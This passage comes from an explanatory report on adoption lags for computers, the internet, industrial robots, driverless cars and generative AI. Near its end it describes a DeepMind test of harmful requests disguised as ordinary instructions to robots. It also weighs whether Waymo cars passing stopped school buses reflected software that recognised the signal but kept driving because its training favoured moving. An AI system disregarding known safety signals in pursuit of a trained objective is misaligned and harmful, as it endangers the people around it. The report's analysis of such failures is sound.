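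Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson found a "productivity J-curve", in which a firm's measured productivity falls in the first years after it invests in IT and later rises. Staff spend time learning the system and redesigning procedures. The statistics count those hours as a cost but do not count the resulting know-how as output, so the firm looks less productive until it starts to benefit from that know-how. These studies support David's view that reorganisation takes time. The hospital results also suggest that some adopters wait years and may never benefit.

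### Five starting dates for the internet

The internet began as the ARPANET, an experimental network funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. According to *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), engineers connected the first computer in September 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and sent the first message between two computers a month later. In 1972 Ray Tomlinson wrote a program for sending and reading email, and Robert Kahn organised the network's first public demonstration that October.

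Kahn and Vint Cerf then designed TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets separate networks exchange messages. All computers on the ARPANET had to switch to it on 1 January 1983, according to the Internet Society's *New Year's Day Marks 30th Anniversary of Major Milestone for Global Internet* (2013). Tim Berners-Lee, working at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, opened the World Wide Web to outsiders in 1991. Two years later a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures and text together and soon ran on home computers.

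Each of these dates gives a different lag. The table uses the household marks and puts the 10% mark for the internet at about 1996, a date extrapolated from the first two surveys.

| Technology | Starting point | Years to 10% of US households | Years to 50% of US households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | ENIAC, 1946 | 40 | 54 |
| Computer | UNIVAC I, 1951 | 35 | 49 |
| Computer | Microprocessor, 1971 | 15 | 29 |
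| Computer | Ready-built home computers, 1977 | 9 | 23 |
| Internet | First ARPANET connection, 1969 | 27 | 32 |
| Internet | First public demonstration, 1972 | 24 | 29 |
| Internet | Switch to TCP/IP, 1983 | 13 | 18 |
| Internet | Web open to outsiders, 1991 | 5 | 10 |
| Internet | Mosaic browser, 1993 | 3 | 8 |

The demonstration date is 1969 if the task is sending a message between distant computers, but 1991 or 1993 is a better choice if the task is letting an untrained person look things up on them. The economists at WIPO count from 1983, which doesn't suit either task particularly well.

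For most of the years before 1991, ordinary households could not join the internet. The network served researchers, and the US government paid for much of it. Greenstein and Prince date the start of commercialisation to 1992, which is the closest equivalent to a public release date. Half of households were online nine years later, so a good part of the 32-year lag came from decisions about who could use the network.

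Once home internet access was on sale, it spread from 10% to 50% of households in between five and six years, while home computers had taken about 14. A household that already had a computer and a telephone line needed only a modem and a subscription. The number of households online was about half the number with a computer in 1997, and 90% of that number by 2001. After that, the internet could not spread much further unless more households bought computers or other devices that could connect.

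The internet probably also sped up the adoption of computers. The share of households with a computer rose by 1.4 percentage points a year between 1984 and 1989, but by about 5 points a year between 1997 and 2000. Prices were falling throughout, so the internet can't explain all of the growth, but it probably gave many families their first good reason to buy a computer. If so, home computers took a long time to spread partly because many families had lacked a good use for one.

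### Basic access and changed work

People could get email at work long before their employers changed how the business ran. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002), in *Digital Dispersion*, measured this difference using a commercial survey of 86,879 American business sites, such as factories and offices, each with more than 100 employees. The interviews took place from June 1998 to December 2000, and the economists adjusted the results to represent all private business sites of that size at the end of 2000.

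They called basic use "participation", which meant a site had internet access for things like email and browsing, or had made a more advanced investment. "Enhancement" meant using internet technology to change internal operations or offer new services. To qualify for enhancement, a site must have committed to at least two projects from a list that included online purchasing, customer service and internet-based software for planning the whole business.

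By these definitions, 88.6% of sites participated, but only 12.6% had reached enhancement. Including sites that were only experimenting with the advanced uses raises the second figure to 23.2%. Participation was above 90% in all but four broad industries. Enhancement was highest in the management of companies, at 27.9%, and in media, telecommunications and data processing, at 26.8%. It was below 6% in restaurants and in passenger transport by road and rail.

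Forman and colleagues knew of no major technology that had spread so fast to such varied industries right after its introduction. They described the internet as less than a decade old, which is fair if one counts from commercialisation, but the ARPANET was 31 years old by then. The 88.6% also includes sites with hundreds of staff even if only one computer was connected. In September 2001 only 38.3% of workers used the internet or email at work. Small businesses, which the survey left out, were less likely to be online.

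Within eight years of 1992, basic internet access had passed 50% of these sites and was close to saturation. By then, just over 10% used the internet to change how their business worked. The study covers a single point in time, so it doesn't show when this deeper use would reach 50%, and a site with no need for online purchasing may never adopt it.

The difference came mostly from the work of adapting software, retraining staff and redesigning procedures to fit a particular business, which economists call co-invention. Email needs very little of this work, but an online ordering system has to connect to the firm's stock records and payment system, and somebody has to handle the orders that go wrong. In a later reading of the same survey, Agrawal and colleagues point out that sites in larger cities were more likely to adopt the advanced uses, probably because expert help was easier to find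 there, but slightly less likely to adopt basic ones. Email was worth most to businesses far from their customers and suppliers.

Most of the industries that used computers heavily around 1980, such as banking, insurance and printing, were medium or heavy users of the advanced internet in 2000. How heavily an industry had used computers would therefore have been a fairly good guide to how heavily it would use the advanced internet.

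### The Therac-25 overdoses

The best-known early deaths from faulty software involved the Therac-25, a machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Only eleven were ever installed. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), AECL built a prototype in 1976 and had a fully computerised version on sale in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. A typical single treatment dose was about 200 rads, and a hospital physicist estimated that the first victim had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

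Even if all eleven machines had run since late 1982, they would have accumulated fewer than 30 machine-years before the first known overdose. By January 1987 the total was at most about 47 machine-years, which gives at least one overdose for every eight machine-years. A quarter of workers already used a computer in 1984, but that use did not reveal a fault in this particular program.

AECL's testing was unlikely to reveal it either. Its quality assurance manager told customers that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. That is little more than a year in a busy clinic, so at the overdose rate seen later, the testers would most likely have had no overdose even if they had used the machine exactly as hospitals did. One of the faults also appeared only when an operator corrected a treatment entry within about eight seconds, which practised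 staff were more likely to do than beginners.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained a related software fault but injured nobody, because separate hardware blocked an unsafe beam. AECL left some of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. The fault had therefore been present for years before it injured anyone, and safe use of the Therac-20 had given false reassurance.

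Recognizing the fault took another ten months after the first overdose. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Washington state that an overdose was impossible and that no similar incidents had occurred. But it had investigated an injury in Ontario the previous summer, and a patient in Georgia had already sued. Each hospital knew only about its own case, and American law did not yet require hospitals to report such injuries to manufacturers. In April 1986, a physicist and an operator reproduced the fault at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where two overdoses had occurred within three weeks. Clinics suspended treatment on all eleven machines in 1987, and *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) records no further accidents after the machines received new safety devices.

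### From the Morris worm to mass malware

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (GAO, 1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the program had infected thousands of computers by the next morning. It got in through two software flaws, guessed passwords, and a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password. It overloaded computers but destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within two days.

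More than 60,000 computers were on the internet at the time. The usual estimate of 6,000 infections, or 10% of those computers, assumed that every site was infected at the same rate as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, or 2% to 5%.

The Morris worm spread in 1988, 19 years after the first ARPANET connection but about eight years before the internet reached 10% of American households. Researchers had already written experimental worms in the network's early days, but the network had since grown. It had about 200 listed host computers in 1982 and, by one estimate, just over half a million users in October 1988. Many of its machines also ran similar software, so one program could break into thousands of them.

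GAO found that security was a low priority at many research sites, and that several vendors had still not supplied fixes for the flaws more than a month after the attack. The attack led to the creation of computer emergency response centres. Experts told the auditors that, with small changes, the worm could have erased files or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks.

Later malware reached far more machines. In May 2000, when about 40% of American households were online, the ILOVEYOU worm spread to millions of computers within days by persuading people to open an email attachment. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. That was at least 60 times as many as the Morris worm had infected, but only about 0.3% of the roughly 125 million computers then connected. So a worm could do more total damage while reaching a much smaller share of the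 network.

Large-scale theft also depended on what people did online. The Morris worm mainly wasted its victims' computing and staff time, and the research computers it reached held few credit card numbers. Kominski and Newburger report that as late as 1997, only 15% of adults who used the internet at home gave shopping as one of their uses. Criminals could not steal card details in bulk from home computers until many more people had started typing them in.

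## Industrial robots

A robot first worked on an American production line in 1961. Half of the major American car makers had begun using robots about 15 years after the industry's first robot, but only about 2% of all American firms had any in 2018. If routine use means adoption by 50% of firms, the lag from demonstration to routine use was about 15 years among major car makers, while adoption among all firms was still below even 10% after 57 years.

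### From one Unimate to five million robots

The American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable mechanical arm in 1954 and received it in 1961. Devol and the engineer Joseph Engelberger had a prototype by 1959. In 1961, a General Motors plant in New Jersey began using their robot, the Unimate, to unload hot castings from a die-casting machine. It repeated a stored series of movements and had no vision or touch sensors. The demonstration date for that task is 1959 if a working prototype is enough, or 1961 if the robot must work on a production line.

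Engelberger's company, Unimation, made no profit until 1975. The number of robots in factories around the world grew about 36% a year, from roughly 3,000 in 1973 to 66,000 in 1983. By 2003 there were about 800,000, compared with the 32 million there would have been if that rate had continued. American car makers had bought heavily in the early 1980s and then cut their orders, and other industries did not make up the difference.

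The latest count from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, found 5 million robots working in factories worldwide in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The table combines IFR's installation figures with robot densities from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

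| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots but ranks only 19th in robots per worker. This ratio can also differ widely between rich neighbours. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) gives Sweden 392 robots per 10,000 workers and Finland 183.

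Robot densities from different editions of the statistics are not reliably comparable. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked China third for 2023, close to Germany and Japan, and put the world average at 162. The new edition gives a lower world average for 2025, although the number of robots kept growing. The Chinese figure now uses employment data from China's national economic census. China had about 2 million robots even before the 2025 installations, according to IFR (2026), so its new density of 193 implies more than 100 million manufacturing workers. South Korea's density also fell, from 1,220 for 2024 in IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* to 1,066 for 2025, although its factories installed 30,000 robots that year.

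### Firms, plants, workers and car factories

Density is an average, so it doesn't measure how many factories have a robot. The American figure of 323 equals one robot for every 31 manufacturing workers, but most of those workers are in plants with either no robots or a great many.

The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey asked firms in every sector about their use of robots between 2016 and 2018. About 2% of firms used them, but those firms were large and employed roughly 15% of workers. In manufacturing, roughly 9% of firms used robots, and they employed a little under half of the sector's workers. These worker shares count everyone employed by a firm that used robots, even if it had only one robot in one plant, so they don't measure how many workers used robots themselves.

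In 1988, 27 years after the first Unimate robot, the Census Bureau surveyed plants with at least 20 employees in the metal, machinery, electrical, transport-equipment and instrument industries. These were among the most promising industries for robots, but only about 8% of the plants had a simple pick-and-place robot, which moves parts from one spot to another.

Robots are much more common in car factories than in other factories. In 2021 the American car industry had about 1,450 robots per 10,000 workers, around five times the average for American manufacturing. Practically every large car plant uses robots to weld bodies, and this has been routine for decades.

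### Mansfield's comparison of Japan and the United States

The economist Edwin Mansfield measured how long large firms took to start using robots. His 1988 paper, *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, used random samples of 100 major American firms and 75 Japanese ones. His fuller paper on the subject, *The diffusion of industrial robots in Japan and the United States* (1989), gives the total as about 200 firms and also estimates how robots would continue to spread.

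Across ten American industries, robots took an average of about 12 years to spread from an industry's first user to half of its major potential users. The average across four Japanese industries was about 8 years. Individual American industries ranged from 1 to 20 years, though the 1-year figure, for miscellaneous machinery, rests on a small sample. Car makers took 15 years in the United States and 6 in Japan.

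These times are shorter than a lag measured from 1961 because they start from each industry's first robot. They also leave out small firms and count a company as a user once it has one robot. Mansfield found that Japan's later start fully explained its faster adoption, since Japanese firms could learn from earlier experience in the United States and elsewhere.

The countries differed much more in depth of use. In 1985, Japanese firms in the sample had four to eight times as many robots per employee as American firms, depending on the industry. Statistics from this period need care because Japan's definition of a robot included manual manipulators and machines that could only repeat a fixed sequence. USITC, the US trade commission, excluded both from its study of the industry in 1979–83. Today's international statistics count only reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes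 (IFR, 2026).

Mansfield attributed much of the difference in depth to the return that firms required. Japanese firms often bought robots that returned 20% a year on the investment, while American firms frequently required 30% or more. Mansfield estimated that Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied the American threshold.

### Why most factories still have no robot

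IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. If this refers to the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000. The robot is usually the smaller part of the total cost, because the buyer also needs a gripper, a fixture that holds each part in exactly the right place, software, safety equipment and an engineer to integrate them. A common rule of thumb puts the complete system at about three times the price of the robot, or about $93,000.

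Suppose that system saves a factory $23,000 a year in wages, a return of about 25%. A firm that required a 20% return would buy it, but one that required 30% would not. If wages were half as high, the return would be about 12% and neither firm would buy it. The same robot can therefore be a good investment in Germany and a poor one where labour is cheap.

Conventional robots also work best on tasks that don't change. If setting up a robot for a new product costs $20,000, that adds 20 cents to each part in a run of 100,000, but $40 in a run of 500. Car makers repeat the same welds for years, while a small workshop may switch products every few days. Even in China, 72% of new robots in 2025 went to the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

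Safety fencing adds to the expense. A heavy arm that can't detect people has to work behind a barrier, which takes up floor space, and the arm has to stop whenever somebody goes in. Since 2008 manufacturers have sold lighter "collaborative" robots that limit their force and speed so they can work near people. These limits make some of them too weak or slow for jobs that a fenced robot does well.

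Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, spread faster than robots, which suggests how much these obstacles matter. Mansfield found that half of the potential American users in an industry had adopted the tools after about 5 years, compared with 12 for robots. A shop could put a numerically controlled lathe in its old lathe's place, but installing a robot often required changing everything around it.

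### A humanoid on car production lines in 2026

Robots that can see, follow spoken or written instructions and handle unfamiliar objects would remove some of these costs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for such robots on 10 November 2026. The model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements.

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Another model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind called the test a proof of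 concept and did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

Those missing numbers matter because if the 96% came from 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 87% and 99%. And if 96% is the rate for a single pick, a robot making two picks a minute would fail about five times an hour. An ordinary welding robot would be useless at that rate. Whether it is acceptable for a picking robot depends on whether the robot notices and corrects its own mistakes or a worker has to stand by.

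The test shows that this task was demonstrated on a real line, rather than in a laboratory, by November 2026 at the latest. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved performance, which dropped only slightly on the real line. If that holds for other tasks, setting up a robot for a new job could become much cheaper. But the model's results on other tasks were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%, so progress on these tasks was very fast.

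The Mercedes-Benz test doesn't show how many factories use such robots, or what a successful pick costs compared with a worker's wages. In September, two months before DeepMind's announcement, the IFR, a trade association, forecast that yearly installations would rise about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, so it was not expecting a sudden jump. The forecast could be too low if reprogramming becomes cheap, but new robots also have to be built, paid for and installed.

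### Deaths, injuries and safety standards

The first recorded deaths came 18 to 20 years after the first installation. On 25 January 1979, a machine that fetched parts from storage racks at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed in to get parts. On 4 July 1981, a robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan, killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had gone inside the safety fence without fully shutting the robot down. The Ford machine was closer to an automated cart than a programmable arm, so under a strict definition of "robot" the first death came in 1981.

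The long wait probably had more to do with the small number of robots than with their safety. If the number of robots grew steadily between the counts for 1961, 1973 and 1983, the world's robots had run for only about 40,000 machine-years by the start of 1979. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US government's workplace-safety institute, counted 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. If an average of 100,000 robots were working there over those 26 years, which is probably an underestimate, there was one death per 63,000 machine-years. That rate would produce 0.6 deaths in 40,000 machine-years, so a first death around 1979 is unsurprising even if early robots were no more dangerous than later ones. The Therac-25 radiation machines, by contrast, gave at least one massive overdose per eight machine-years.

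Accident investigators have found that many injuries happen during programming, maintenance, testing or adjustment, when somebody has a reason to be within the robot's reach. A test of normal production, with everyone outside the fence, would miss most of that danger. Robots also took over some hazardous jobs, including unloading hot castings, which the first Unimate did, so a count of robot accidents leaves out the injuries that robots prevented.

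Safety rules followed soon after the first deaths. Japan introduced requirements for guarding robots in 1983, the United States had a national robot safety standard by 1986, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own in 1992. All three were introduced while most factories still had no robots. ISO last revised its standard in 2025.

Humanoids raise problems that a fence and an emergency stop don't solve. Cutting the power halts a bolted-down arm, but a walking robot may fall on someone. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language also give people a new way to misuse them. DeepMind released a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones, and 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the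 arms at Mercedes-Benz.

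## Driverless cars

In July 1995 a minivan steered itself most of the way across the United States. In October 2020, 25 years later, members of the public in Phoenix, Arizona, could order a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Routine use is still far off. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, accounts for about one in 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

### From a steering program to a driverless taxi

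Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University took their minivan, NavLab 5, from Pittsburgh to San Diego. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), a program called RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. It used video of lane markings, road edges, ruts and the car ahead to find the centre of the lane. The researchers took the wheel when new asphalt had no markings, or when low sun and shadows interfered with the program. They also worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. The trip demonstrated supervised steering on highways. The first product to come out of it warned commercial drivers when they drifted out of their lane.

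DARPA, the defence research agency, then ran contests for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no entrant got further than eight miles into a desert course. In October 2005 five finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won. Six finished the November 2007 contest, which Carnegie Mellon's car won. That course ran through mock city streets, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars, though not pedestrians.

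In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, took the first driverless ride on public roads. He travelled alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. Google's project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

| Task | Demonstration date | Years until the public service of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on highways, with people supervising and braking | 1995 | 25 |
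| Crossing a desert course with nobody aboard | 2005 | 15 |
| Driving in mock city traffic with nobody aboard | 2007 | 13 |
| Carrying a passenger on public roads with nobody at the wheel | 2015 | 5 |

The 2015 ride is the closest to a taxi service, so five years is the fairest estimate of the lag between demonstration and release. Anyone relying only on the 1995 headlines would have started counting 20 years too early.

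### One mile in 16,000

Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Their driverless total across all cities reached one million miles in January 2023. Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and Fraga (2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*) reports that it had passed 300 million by late October.

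Waymo's rides also grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Weekly rides exceeded 400,000 by February 2026, and the service covered 15 American cities by late October, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates between 550,000 and 700,000 paid rides a week in November, or roughly one for every 550 Americans. The firmest recent figure is for California, where Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to calculate about 357,000 rides a week in September.

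Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026, a rate of 200 million a year, or 0.006% of the 2022 national total. Waymo's driverless mileage to date equals what Americans drive in about 50 minutes.

Waymo's mileage would have to grow 1,600-fold to reach 10% of the miles driven in the United States. Its California mileage nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and if its total mileage doubled every year, it would reach 10% in about 2037. But its California rides grew by only 53% over the same year, and at that rate it would reach 10% in about 2043. Both dates assume that growth doesn't slow, although it did for electric motors. They also leave out other operators, most of which publish little or no mileage data.

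### Miles per failure

A driverless car that completes 99% of its trips is less reliable than that figure suggests. Passenger rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, so one failure in 100 trips is one every 425 miles. Each additional nine in the completion rate multiplies that distance by ten. The table's figures for human drivers come from the crash data in Teoh and colleagues' study, which cover city streets but not freeways.

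| Trips without a failure | Miles per failure | Human drivers' record over a similar distance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 425 | |
| 99.9% | 4,250 | |
| 99.99% | 42,500 | |
| 99.999% | 425,000 | A police-reported crash every 246,000 miles, an injury crash every 671,000 |
| 99.9999% | 4.25 million | |
| 99.99999% | 42.5 million | A fatal crash every 45 million miles |

If every failure caused a crash, the 99% car would need about three tenfold reductions in its failure rate to match the human rate of police-reported crashes, and five to match the human rate of fatal ones. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving team, calls this a "march of nines", in which each nine, or tenfold reduction, takes about the same work. If each reduction took three years, five would take 15 years.

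The claim that each step takes equal effort is only a rule of thumb. Once engineers have fixed the common failures, they need ten times as many miles of driving to find as many of the rarer ones, which should make each step harder. But a growing fleet covers that distance sooner. A failure that occurs once in 10 million miles would probably not have appeared in Waymo's first million miles, but in spring 2026 the fleet drove 10 million miles every 18 days.

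The 1995 figure is a share of miles, so it doesn't measure how often the researchers took the wheel. If they took it for one mile at a time, they did so 50 times, or once every 57 miles. If they took it for a tenth of a mile at a time, they did so about once every six miles.

Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or once every 206 miles. That is about four times per 100 rides, so if needing help counts as a failure, Waymo's cars haven't clearly reached even 99% reliability. Over the same period, Waymo reported 201 collisions, including trivial contacts, or one every 166,000 miles. A company can therefore open a driverless service while its cars still get stuck fairly often, as long as they nearly always stop safely and somebody can help. In 1995,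 by contrast, the car would probably have left the road if a researcher hadn't taken the wheel.

### Maps, permits, money and liability

Being reliable in one city isn't enough for driverless cars to operate in another. Waymo's cars run only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo also widens access in stages. It served San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa for months before opening the service to everybody there on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). In August, California's regulator approved an expansion to 18 counties, and Waymo said the rollout would be gradual.

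The fleet is also expensive. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. In California, Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter. Each car drives about 52,000 miles a year, so covering 10% of American mileage would take around six million cars. FutureSearch found 4,488 Waymo cars in recall filings from November.

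Removing the driver also changes who is responsible for a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel, not the company. A driverless service has no such employee, so claims fall on the operator or manufacturer. This liability may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

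### Scoring old forecasts

This section separates the forecasts below into claims about capability (a car can drive itself), release (the public can use driverless cars) and scale (many people use them).

| Forecast | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NavLab researchers, 1995: fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years | Capability | First public-road ride with nobody at the wheel after 20 years |
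| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people would have access within five years | Release | Eight years |
| Dean Pomerleau, 2015: commercially available in five or ten years | Release | A public taxi service after five years |
| Ford, 2016: high-volume driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Release and scale | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Scale | None in 2020 |
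| eWeek, 2025: a million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 if growth continued | Scale | Just over 400,000 in February 2026 |

Pomerleau's two forecasts were the most accurate, although the 1995 one comes from his recollection 20 years later. The 1995 forecast looks right only if one ride on a chosen route counts as "fully autonomous driving", because no car could drive itself everywhere by 2015. His 2015 forecast was right about taxis but not about cars for private buyers.

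The forecasts of scale were the least accurate. Musk's depended on a capability that Tesla did not yet have, so it failed before fleet size became the constraint. The eWeek forecast is more instructive because the capability already existed. Rides had grown 25-fold in two years, and at that rate they would have reached a million a week by about February 2026, but they grew only about 1.6-fold in the ten months to that date.

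A newer plan also looks likely to fall short. In February 2026 Waymo said its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, but by late October it had added about nine. Waymo (2026) also used the looser phrase "laying the groundwork", which a company can do without carrying any passengers. The table can't give an average error because it covers only a handful of well-known forecasts, and people remember spectacular misses.

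### Crash rates over 50 million miles

The best recent independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers is the study by Teoh and colleagues, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Simply comparing crash reports would be biased against driverless cars, because their operators had to report even a scrape, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported to the police.

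The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. Only 22% met that test, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

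Some of the injury difference is because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. The researchers also could not adjust for the time of day, and their judgements about which crashes to count were subjective. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human drivers' rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

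No Waymo car in the study had a fatal crash, but this is weak evidence about deaths because human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison for deaths, even after 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the institute's result.

### Failures in testing, early service and a large fleet

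On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid false alarms. They relied on the employee behind the wheel to intervene, but she was looking at a phone.

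The fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018 was a failure of perception, design and supervision. It happened two and a half years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and only three months after Uber announced its two-millionth self-driven mile. One death can't establish a rate, but Uber's cars had driven a small fraction of the 45 million miles that human drivers average per fatal crash.

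On 2 October 2023, less than two months after California let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise intended its cars to pull over after a minor collision, so the error was in how the software perceived the crash.

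Cruise's staff then failed to make the dragging clear to regulators. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report. No test of the car could have revealed the concealment, which was human misconduct. Cruise estimated that a similar crash might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which was more than its fleet had driven without drivers at the time.

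A larger fleet can reveal problems, as two Waymo incidents show. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their shared software misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo recalled its fleet to update the software. Two years later, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross junctions without working lights, though many requested confirmation from remote staff. Ten test cars would hardly have strained those staff, but the larger fleet sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars blocked streets.

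Regulators can also halt part of a service long after release. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. On 11 November California restricted Waymo's freeway driving again, and within a week the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to FutureSearch.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo did not intend this behaviour, and it is the closest of these cases to an alignment failure. If the software had not recognised the signal, this was another perception error. It would resemble an alignment failure much more closely if the software had recognised the signal but driven on because its training favoured keeping moving. The number of illegal passes doesn't show which of these happened.

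## Language models and AI agents: how quickly use has followed ability

Within three years of ChatGPT's release, half of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Daily use of AI at work has grown much more slowly, reaching 16% of American employees in August 2026, nearly four years after the release. Nobody has good figures on how much work people hand to AI without supervising it.

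### From trying a chatbot to leaving it unsupervised

The table counts from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 was already writing fluent text in 2020, so counting from that demonstration would add about two and a half years to each figure.

| Kind of use in the United States | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|
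| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | Under 1.7 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Adults who use generative AI weekly, for any purpose | Unknown | 3.5 at most |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Under 1 | 3.2 |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 2.7 | Not reached |
| Firms that use AI in producing goods or services | About 3 | Not reached |
| Work delegated without supervision | No survey | No survey |

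Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users used it every week, and a quarter used it every day. If these figures describe the same people, they imply that about 56% of adults were weekly users and 16% were daily users.

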